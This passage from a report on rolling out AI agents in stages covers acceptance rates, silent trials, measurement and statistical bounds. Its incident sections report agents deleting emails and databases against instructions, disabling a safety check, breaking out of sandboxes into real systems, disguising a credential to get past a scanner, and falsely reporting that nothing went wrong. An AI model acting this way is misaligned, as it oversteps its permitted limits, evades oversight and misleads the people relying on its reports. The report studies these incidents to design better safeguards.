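| The proposal was acceptable, but the operator preferred something else or added an optional step | 37.2% |
| The model lacked information or abilities, such as reading a customer's photo | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

More than a third of the rejections were therefore not evidence of an error. An operator might have softened a sentence or opened another tab to check something that the procedure doesn't require. In a fifth of all rejections, the model proposed closing the chat but the operator kept working. Some of those operators were being thorough, but leaving out required steps was also among the model's most common mistakes.

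This analysis shows that a 50.8% acceptance rate understates the quality of the messages. It covers only rejections, so it can't show how many of the accepted proposals were wrong.

### Effects on time and quality

T-Tech then ran three experiments on live traffic, assigning customers to groups at random. It measured operators' active time per customer, counting fully automated sessions as zero.

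| Comparison | Customers per group | Active time before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone, then automation | 15,500 | 227.37 s → 139.15 s | 39% |
| Scripted chatbot with operators, then automation | 77,000 | 124.67 s → 104.72 s | 16% |
| Automation with a person confirming the end, then without | 17,000 | 187.66 s → 150.13 s | 20% |

For the last comparison, Borovkov and colleagues report a 25% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 28%. But by their reported times, the saving of 37.53 seconds is a 20% reduction. It is 25% of the new time, so they may have divided by the new time instead of the old one.

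The 45% automation figure also includes sessions in which the customer didn't reply to the agent in time. T-Tech counts these as automated and treats any later message as a new session, so the figure doesn't distinguish customers who gave up in frustration from those who got what they needed. A better measure for the shop would be how many customers write again about the same problem within, say, a week.

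The evidence on quality is better. Trained evaluators blindly scored random samples of chats from 0 to 100, using the company's existing form for human operators. They sampled 400 chats per slice of traffic each day, enough to estimate a day's average to within about three points. They found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three experiments.

Rare but serious failures can still have little effect on an average score. If each group in a week-long experiment supplied 400 chats a day, a difference of less than about 1.6 points could easily go undetected. If the agent handled one chat in 200 so badly that it scored 0 instead of 90, the average would fall by only 0.45 points. The scores are therefore good evidence against a general decline in service, but not against one serious failure a day at the shop's volume.

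The paper is inconsistent about which actions ran without approval. According to its method description, the critic can release messages to customers, but according to its ethics statement, messages and irreversible account changes require explicit human approval. The paper also says that T-Tech limited automation to low-risk actions, so the time savings may not carry over to refunds, let alone deletions.

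### Silent trials in medicine

T-Tech's operators saw each proposal before they decided, and some may have accepted an answer they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Hospitals avoid this with silent trials, the medical version of shadow mode. A model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a trial kept a Toronto children's hospital from using a faulty model. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from its original data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it ranks every obstructed kidney above every unobstructed one and 0.5 is chance. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it silently on 523 kidneys from 150 new patients, and its score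 fell to 0.50.

The model had classified every kidney as obstructed. Its sensitivity, the share of obstructed kidneys it detected, had therefore risen from 92% to 100%, but its specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys it correctly cleared, had dropped from 69% to zero. A team that tracked only sensitivity would have thought the model had improved.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and had more obstructions on the right side. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score recovered to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

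Testing on the old images could not have exposed this fault, because they were all in the right format. The shop's agent could have a similar problem if its developers tested it on photos uploaded through the website, but many customers now send them from a phone in a format it reads badly. A week in shadow mode would probably reveal this before any customer lost a refund.

The second trial also shows that a good result can mean little for a rare group. Kwong and colleagues checked the model separately by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found a sensitivity above 90% in every group they could assess. Sensitivity was 100% for infants with both kidneys swollen, but the trial's data contain only one obstructed kidney in this group, so the figure rests on a single correct prediction. Sensitivity was also 100% for girls, based on six obstructed kidneys.

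Other hospitals have used silent trials to prepare for live use. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital that predicted how long each patient would stay. For six months in 2024, the hospital recorded predictions for 1,052 admissions without showing them to clinicians, and compared them with the actual stays. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British health service team ran an X-ray system in shadow mode, then used the findings to choose its settings and write the safety case, the formal argument that it is safe enough to use.

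Silent trials in medicine vary widely in terminology and reporting and lack formal guidance, according to Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), cited in the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* does recommend using the silent phase to check whether the necessary data arrive on time and how many alerts the system would produce. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also suggests stress-testing a model, for example with images distorted by metal implants, before it influences any patient's care. The shop could likewise test its agent on an order paid partly by gift card instead of waiting for one to come in.

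Silent trials suit these medical models particularly well because each model's task ends when it makes a prediction. For the shop's agent, shadow mode shows more about the first decision in each case than about later steps, because those steps depend on writes that shadow mode never makes.

### Why matching past decisions is not the same as being right

Shadow mode produces the agent's decision and a person's decision on the same case, but the person's decision may be wrong. Even the Toronto study partly treated human decisions as the correct answer, because it defined an obstructed kidney as one that surgeons eventually operated on. Length of stay is a more independent measure, although doctors partly decide that too.

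A randomised trial in primary care shows how much human decisions can differ from expert judgement. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a language model checked clinicians' notes and raised a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in 28.4% of cases.

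The model would have scored below 20% if the developers had graded it by how often clinicians fully agreed with it, even though experts mostly approved of it. These cases are not typical, because they are only the ones where the model flagged a problem with what the clinician had written, and expert panels also make mistakes. But a team in shadow mode studies this kind of disagreement, so the shop should expect some of its agent's apparent errors to be errors by its staff.

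A system's advice can follow written guidelines and still be harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model for advice. The model's guidance on managing the patient matched local guidelines in 1,455 encounters (99%), but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Only 14 encounters failed the guideline check, so at least 101 of those with harmful advice had passed it. Clinicians left 67 harmful recommendations in their final notes. The tool also fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters, a benefit that the 99% figure doesn't measure either.

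The shop's past decisions have similar problems. If employees routinely refund anyone who complains twice, whatever the policy says, an agent that does the same will match them perfectly. If there are two good answers, such as a $40 refund or a new jug, an agent that chooses the one the employee didn't will look wrong. T-Tech's offline tests had this weakness because they measured how often the model's next action matched the operator's.

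T-Tech's blind scoring is one way to avoid the problem, because it applies the same standard to human and automated sessions. The shop could give a supervisor the customer's messages, the order and the policy, and ask for a decision before revealing what the agent or the employee did. The sample should include cases where the agent and the employee agreed, because any mistakes they share will be in those cases.

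### GitHub's two measurement rules

To compare predictions with later outcomes, the shop needs reliable records of both. GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it and to record who made each later correction.

If the shop doesn't save the agent's proposal, it has to reconstruct it later. The payment log includes the $40 the customer received, but not the $112 the agent first proposed or the reviewer's decision to reduce it. Running the agent again doesn't reliably produce the same proposal. Someone who knows that the customer was a fraudster may also see suspicion in the agent's notes that wasn't there. The saved record should therefore include the proposed action, the information the agent had read, and the versions of the model and instructions it was using.

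For each correction, GitHub recommends recording whether a person or a program made the change, whether it was manual or automatic, how much the team trusts the source, and which repository it came from. Suppose three changes follow the $40 refund. A supervisor cancels it because the photo shows someone else's blender. An accounting program moves it into a different category overnight. The agent itself raises it to $50 after the customer complains. Only the supervisor's change is good evidence that the original decision was wrong. If the shop treated the agent's own change as a correction and used it for training, the shop would be relying on the agent to judge its own work.

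T-Tech's analysis of rejections suggests adding a reason to each correction, since even a trusted supervisor may change an email because they dislike its tone. The team considered replacing accept and reject with five grades: acceptable as it is, acceptable with minor edits, incorrect, missing a check, or following the wrong procedure.

The lack of a correction is much weaker evidence than a correction, because perhaps nobody checked the refund. The shop should record which refunds someone examined and mark the others "unknown" instead of counting them as correct.

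### What to record for each type of action

These cases suggest a set of measures that the shop should keep separately for refunds, emails and deletions. For refunds, they might look like this:

| Measure | What the shop would record |
|---|---|
| Errors weighted by severity | Money overpaid or withheld, plus a set cost for harm such as revealing a customer's address |
| Wrong target or amount | Payments to the wrong customer, order or card, and the difference from the correct sum |
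| Overreach | Refunds or store credit that nobody requested or authorised |
| Missed actions | Customers who were owed a refund and received only an apology |
| Edits before approval | Whether the reviewer changed the sum, the recipient or just the wording |
| Reviewer detection rate | The share of seeded errors that reviewers stop |
| Handing back to people | Cases the agent referred without need, and cases it should have referred but didn't |
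| Coverage of rare cases | How many refunds of each unusual kind the agent has handled, such as gift cards or foreign currencies |
| Later reversals | Refunds that a person or a bank reversed, with the date and reason |

T-Tech's scoring form already separates several of these. It distinguishes misinformation with critical consequences from misinformation without them, and has separate entries for taking an action the customer didn't request and for failing to escalate a case. Many teams will overlook missed actions because they leave no proposal to approve. If the agent apologises for a broken blender and closes the case, the reviewer never sees the refund it should have proposed, and the acceptance rate doesn't count it. The shop can find these errors only by auditing cases in which the agent proposed nothing.

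The correct sum and the paid sum should come from independent records. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) reports an example from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, where agents help run the systems that choose which products to show users. Employees set a weight for each product. When an agent compared these settings with the live system, one product's actual weight was 67 times lower than the configured one. Another program had changed it, so a preview based on the settings would have looked normal.

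In the same deployment, the success rate depended on how success was defined. Over 78 days, the platform carried out 1,624 commands, of which 78.6% succeeded. Rates for the commonly used commands ranged from 58.7% for checking whether a day's data had arrived to 95.3% for combining tables. But many of the "failed" checks had correctly found that the data weren't there yet. Counting these as successes raises the overall rate to about 83.7%. The shop similarly needs to decide whether to count it as a success when an agent correctly declines to pay a refund because the parcel hasn't come back.

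Two rates are needed to measure how well a model decides when to hand an action back to a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tested models that decide whether a proposed action should run, go to a person or be refused. The over-ask rate is the share of actions fit to run unattended that a model sends to a person anyway. The under-ask rate is the share of actions needing a person's answer that it lets run. DeepSeek-V3 had an over-ask rate of only 3.7% because it rarely asked at all, and its under-ask rate was above 57%.

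Chen and colleagues trained a model with an adjustable threshold for deciding whether to run an action or ask about it. Raising the threshold leads to more unnecessary questions and fewer unauthorised actions. The shop could set it high for deletions, where an extra question takes a few minutes, and lower for routine emails. Language models produced most of the test labels and the researchers checked them, so the shop would need to label some of its own cases before relying on any particular setting.

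At Tencent, an agent that diagnoses failed training jobs can't offer its own fix for one-click approval when its stated confidence is below 0.4. The employee has to write the fix instead, so they can't simply approve a doubtful proposal, as they could in ordinary referral. Under a similar rule, a shop reviewer would have to come up with the refund amount for each doubtful case. Ao and colleagues tried the approval process in only 16 runs with test users, too few to estimate how often people would approve or whether they would decide better.

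### How 98% acceptance can hide a costly failure

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds in 20 days and the reviewer approves 980 unchanged. The 20 that the reviewer refuses would each have overpaid the customer by $5, so the refusals save $100.

Of the 980 approved refunds, 976 are correct. In each of the other four, the agent refunded the full $400 price of a coffee machine when the customer was owed $40 for a missing part. The automated limit doesn't stop these payments because each is below the order total, and the reviewer sees a polite customer, a real order and a fluent explanation. The four refunds overpay by a total of $1,440.

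The acceptance rate is 98%. The reviewer also caught 20 of the 24 errors, a detection rate of 83%, which would be higher than in most of the experiments described earlier. But the errors would have cost $1,540, and the review prevented only $100 of that, or 6.5%. In both rates, a $5 mistake and a $360 mistake each count as one error.

Another agent might set 100 of its 1,000 refunds $5 too high and make no other mistakes. If the reviewer refused those 100, the agent's acceptance rate would be only 90%, but the shop would lose nothing except the reviewer's time. If the shop promoted agents by acceptance rate, it would choose the first agent and lose $1,440 every 20 days.

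Recording the money at stake exposes this problem only if someone finds the four bad refunds. The reviewer missed them, so the shop would need a second check of a random sample, with extra attention to large sums. Rechecking every refund above $200 would find all four, probably without much work.

### Promoting one type of action at a time

The gap between transfers and messages at T-Tech is a good reason to promote types of action separately. A single target for all actions can be met even when the difficult ones do poorly. If three-quarters of the automated actions are transfers with 95% acceptance and the rest are messages with 75%, the combined acceptance rate is 90%, even though operators would reject a quarter of the messages. T-Tech's method avoids this by allowing different thresholds for actions of different importance.

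GitLab, which sells software for developing and running code, also advises teams to let each step in a workflow move through the rollout stages separately. It recommends setting a success rate and a minimum number of cases in advance, then tracking how often the agent hands work back and whether it keeps stopping for the same reason. It warns against treating a rise in these stops as failure, because the agent may be right to ask.

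GitLab illustrates its advice with an unnamed company that introduced automated code review. The first attempt produced so many false or useless comments that engineers stopped trusting it. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams. The tools found problems that people had missed, and the company expanded their use. Later it let an agent attempt to fix the problems, with a person checking the result. GitLab gives no figures, so the example shows that a company can recover from a failed start but not how well the final system worked.

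GitLab also suggests that once a step meets its target, the team should regularly ask why the agent doesn't yet have more autonomy. That makes sense for routine emails. For account deletions, the shop should instead require a justification for giving the agent more autonomy, because removing the reviewer would save only a few minutes a day and there are too few deletions for the shop to be confident in a good record.

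T-Tech divides its traffic by the customer's problem as well as by type of action, and trains separate models for each problem group. Groups with too few examples stay in the suggestion stage, because the critic may be unreliable for them. The shop could likewise automate refunds for late deliveries, which are common and easy to check, while a reviewer still decides on refunds for damaged goods.

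### Returning to an earlier stage

Promoting an agent to act alone is safer if the company can reverse the decision quickly. T-Tech watches each group of sessions for a drop in the estimate of how many actions operators would accept, more refusals to close a session, more corrections, and lower customer satisfaction. If any of these crosses its limit, the system automatically goes back to making suggestions in that group, while other groups continue as before.

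The team then retrains both models on recent data, including the operators' new decisions, and sets the threshold again. Automation resumes at the stage in which a person confirms the end of each session, and the agent must pass that stage with the new models before it runs without confirmation. T-Tech doesn't report how often this has happened or how much damage occurred before a limit triggered.

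At Tencent, people made a similar decision by hand. A new recommendation model did well in most regions for customers of one mobile carrier but much worse for another carrier's customers. The company returned nine groups to the old fixed rules after an analysis found that the model would probably earn less than the rules in those groups. Ao and colleagues expected the change to raise revenue per impression there by 14–45%, which is a forecast rather than a measured result.

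Limits based on rates work for frequent actions. With 50 refunds a day, the shop can notice within a few days that reviewers are correcting twice as many as before. A change in the rate would take weeks to show for deletions, which happen once a day, so a single wrong deletion should be enough to send all deletions back to an earlier stage. A single refund paid to the wrong person should do the same for refunds, however good the average is.

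Some signals arrive too late to protect the shop. If banks take three weeks to report fraudulent refunds, the agent will have paid about 1,050 more refunds before the first report arrives. Later reversals help in judging whether a promotion was right, but the automatic return needs faster signals, such as a jump in the average refund or several refunds to the same card. Missing information should also trigger it. The medical guide that recommends a silent phase also says hospitals should suspend a system when its required inputs are unavailable. Similarly, an agent that can no longer open customers' photos should stop deciding on damage claims.

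Promotion can cut off the evidence for these limits, because once an agent acts alone, reviewers no longer accept or reject its most confident actions, which now make up most of its work. T-Tech's evaluators fill part of this gap by scoring a random sample that includes fully automated sessions. The shop would also need to keep scoring a random sample after promotion, for example by having someone check 20 completed refunds a day against the customer's messages and the payment record.

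## Incidents in which review or isolation failed

Companies choose which rollouts to write up, so failures are easier to find in bug reports, users' complaints and the explanations companies publish after an accident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have.

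### What the 290 reports can show

Most of the reports (205) are GitHub issues. The others come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 that remained, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and checked its work.

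User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the approval prompt showed too little for the user to judge the action, and a few involved both. The researchers also traced causes to the model in 168 reports and to the harness in 218. These counts can overlap because one accident can have several causes.

These counts can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions went well over the same two years. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost comment. A user who refuses a bad command has little reason to file a bug report, so the collection contains few cases in which review worked.

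In 80 reports, 28% of the total, agents were allowed to act without asking. Anthropic has reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so a share of 28% would be unremarkable even if bypassing the checks made no difference. The two figures cover different products and periods, so comparing them doesn't show whether bypassing is especially dangerous or safe.

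The reports are more useful for learning how accidents unfold. Of the incidents and attacks whose outcome is known, 40% caused damage that the user could not fully repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and right afterwards reported that no problems had occurred. The shop therefore can't rely on its agent's closing note to learn that a refund went wrong.

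### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had gained her trust. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

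Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. According to Yue, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait. Her explanation is plausible, but no independent analysis has confirmed it.

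That instruction was the only safeguard against unapproved deletions, because the agent could delete messages all along and no software held a deletion until Yue confirmed it. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting until she reached the computer it was running on.

The release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published shortly afterwards list more phrases that stop the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Yue had typed both, although the notes don't mention her case. The change makes the emergency stop more dependable, but the phrase must still be the whole message, and the change doesn't make the agent hold deletions for approval.

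Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which compaction had removed a user's instruction, and 38 in which the model ignored one. A better model might stop ignoring instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that had been removed from its context.

### A code freeze and a shared database

The Replit deletion in July 2025 also involved an unenforced instruction, along with a boundary that the user wrongly believed existed. Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

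Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says he had repeated the freeze instruction eleven times in capital letters. Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still make changes. SaaStr also admits it never imagined that the preview and the live app shared a database. According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production, so work that looked like a trial run changed live records.

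The damage was smaller than some headlines suggested. Heise notes that the data were real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, which much of the coverage repeated, is weak evidence of the cause. A model generates such explanations after the fact, and the same agent had wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered.

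Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring data, and a planning-only mode. Replit (2025) released Plan mode that September. In this mode, the user and the agent discuss the work and list tasks, which the agent later carries out in a separate build mode. This is close to the report-only stage described earlier, and it lets the user ask questions without risking the code.

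Plan mode alone would probably not have saved the database, because the agent can act again once the user switches to build mode. SaaStr also doubted that plan mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the development and production databases addresses the cause more directly, since an agent that ignores a freeze can then damage only the development copy. Replit's *Production Databases* now describes this separation as part of the product.

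### Gates with gaps and approvals without information

Yue and Lemkin had no enforced gate. In other cases a gate existed but did not cover what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which the harness applied its rules to its own file tools but not to shell commands, which can do the same things. A user who had blocked deletion in the settings could reasonably think the agent could not delete anything. The shop would make the same mistake if it put an approval gate on the refund tool but forgot to put one on the tool that issues gift cards.

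A gate also fails if the agent can turn it off. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried it with the check disabled. The log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to models taking more initiative than the user intended. It built the automated reviewer described earlier partly to block such actions.

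Even when a gate covers an action, it works only if someone reads the request. The users in the 80 auto-approval reports had already given up the chance to do so. Zhong and colleagues explain that a session without auto-approval can involve hundreds of prompts. One Cursor user had good reason to let the agent delete duplicate files but no practical way to allow only those deletions. The user turned off deletion protection, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

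Reading the prompt would not have helped much in the 31 reports where it was uninformative. Such a prompt typically shows the command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a project's setup program looks routine, but approving it permits anything the program does.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which shows the effects instead. It stores an agent's file changes separately, so later commands use the changed files while the originals stay intact until the user accepts the result. When working with files, the agent therefore doesn't have to continue from an invented reply, as it does in an ordinary dry run. The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation.

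Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. With it, the agent received a list of changed files after every command and reversed the damage by itself in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for example when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. Those changes still needed the user's approval, but the experiment used a program in place of the user, so the results don't show whether a person would have rejected them. The method also works only for changes to files, not for the shop's emails.

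### Evaluations with an open connection

Tests of what a model can do before its release depend on isolation, much as trial targets do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how isolation failed while the company's models attempted capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open.

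In six runs, Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target in four runs. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

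The network boundary should have prevented these incidents, but nobody had checked it properly before the exercises began. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened or read enough of the records afterwards. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July. It started looking because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

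Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, so about one in 23,500 led to a break-in. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection, so this rate doesn't measure how likely a model with such a connection is to attack a real company. If only a small share had one, the risk in those runs was much higher. An average over all runs can hide a fault that affects only one configuration.

In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). By the end of August, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

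The evidence supports the later view. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company's system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, so a mistaken network setting can't explain that case. eSecurity Planet reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

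Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It paused external tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests more briefly. It also suspended some higher-risk training environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic had resumed external testing with new safeguards by 31 August. Its changes include a classifier for real-time detection.

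In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. This is like a seeded error, but tests the agent instead of the reviewer. The shop could build a similar case on a trial target, with a customer who is owed nothing and a refund tool left unlocked, to see whether the agent uses the tool.

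### OpenAI takes a model back a stage

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that appeared during limited internal use of a model that had already gone through the company's existing evaluations. OpenAI designed the model to work on a task for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

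In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post the results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions, however, were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed these, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, and opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

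In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its attempt to use a credential, the model disguised the credential and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it did so to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls examined actions one at a time, so they could miss the harm in the whole sequence, and its evaluations had not captured behaviour over such long runs.

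OpenAI paused internal access and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, addressing a weakness that also appeared in a different form in Yue's case. It gave users a clearer view of long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session so that the user can decide whether to continue.

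OpenAI tested the changes by putting the model back into a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI doesn't publish how many situations it replayed or what share of actions the safeguards caught, and the model may not repeat the same action in a replay. The company had also built the safeguards in response to these kinds of failure, so the test provides little evidence that they would catch new kinds. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the rating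 may partly reflect luck.

Even so, this is a good example of going back a stage. When real use contradicted the earlier evaluations, OpenAI paused access and then restored only part of it. But this applied to one monitored use of one model. The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment. A company that tightens control over its internal deployment may still have weaker boundaries around its tests.

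### What a longer dry run could have revealed

In these cases, testing the particular boundary involved would have helped more than running the trial for more weeks under the same conditions, though people often ask for a longer trial after an accident.

| Cause | Example | Would more weeks of the same trial reveal it? | More direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction mistaken for a gate | Yue's inbox, Replit's code freeze | Not reliably, because the agent may comply throughout | Remove the instruction on a trial target and see whether the harness still holds the action |
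| A gate that does not cover the action | Shell commands outside the file rules | Only if the agent happens to use the uncovered tool | Call every tool with the gate switched on |
| An approval nobody read | Actions that users approved in advance | No | Seed errors and measure how many reviewers stop |
| A test environment connected to the real world | Replit's shared database, Anthropic's evaluations | Perhaps, but by causing real damage | Check the connections before the agent starts |
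| Behaviour that appears only in long runs | OpenAI's long-horizon model | Only if individual runs last longer | Run tasks for as long as they will last in production |

Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so even another year of testing might not have revealed the fault. A dry run on the real inbox, with the harness blocking deletions, would probably have revealed it on the first day. After losing the instruction, the agent would have produced a list of proposed deletions, and no emails would have gone missing. The shop could look for the same fault by testing its agent on its longest customer conversations instead of waiting for a long one to arrive.

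A longer trial can do harm if its isolation is faulty. Each additional run in Anthropic's misconfigured environment was another chance to reach a real company, and the break-ins went unnoticed for months because nobody was looking for them. If the shop's dry run doesn't cover gift cards, a longer run makes the team more likely to discover the gap, but they will discover it by finding gift cards that customers have already spent.

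Long-run behaviour is the only cause for which a longer dry run is clearly the right test, and only if each run lasts longer. A thousand separate five-minute cases don't show what an agent does in its tenth hour. Short cases are a fair test if the shop starts a new session for every customer. If it later lets one session run all day to save money, the agent will carry the morning's refunds, refusals and partly retained instructions into the afternoon, and the shop will need new dry runs that last a full day.

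## How many clean runs show that an agent is safe enough

A dry run has to include enough cases as well as test the right boundary. An agent that fails on average once in 500 cases still has an 82% chance of getting through 100 without a failure, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence that an agent fails less often than that. To judge a clean record, the shop needs to know the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce it.

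### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each run fails with the same probability $p$, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others. The chance that all $n$ runs are clean is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

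The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above the limit would produce a record this clean less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the shop had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the formula to the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 25.9%, so ten clean runs aren't enough to tell an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes a tool for controlling agents' actions, but anyone can check the calculation.

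The table shows how long the shop would need, with 200 cases, 50 refunds and one account deletion a day.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean runs needed | All cases | Refunds | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | under a day | under a day | 29 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days | 6 days | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days | 60 days | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 months | 20 months | 82 years |

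Each failure raises the number of cases needed. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs 2,995 cases with no failures, about 4,740 with one and about 6,300 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control software trained by trial and error, reports the same pattern for a looser target. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

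Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means one failure every five days at 200 cases a day, or 73 a year. Taneja and Weber warn against treating a limit on each action as a limit on total harm. An agent that fails in 0.5% of its actions has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions. If the shop can tolerate only ten failures a year, it should use that number to set the acceptable failure rate, which is about 1 in 7,300 cases.

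Attackers make this worse because they can choose how often to try. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on testing whether agents can complete dangerous tasks, distinguishes a clean record on single attempts from the risk of a campaign of many. If a false story about a cracked jug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working each time, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one refund. The risk is higher still if each attempt builds on earlier ones, for example because the agent remembers accepting part of the story.

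### Rare actions

The shop can't wait eight years for 2,995 deletions, but it can run old or newly written deletion requests on a trial target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that testers can examine a slow system much faster than real time. In their example, a system that receives one input a month could be tested to an extremely strict standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

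Someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than the test. If the agent needs a minute for each deletion request, 2,995 requests take about 50 hours of computing. If a person then needs two minutes to judge each result, checking them all takes about another 100 hours.

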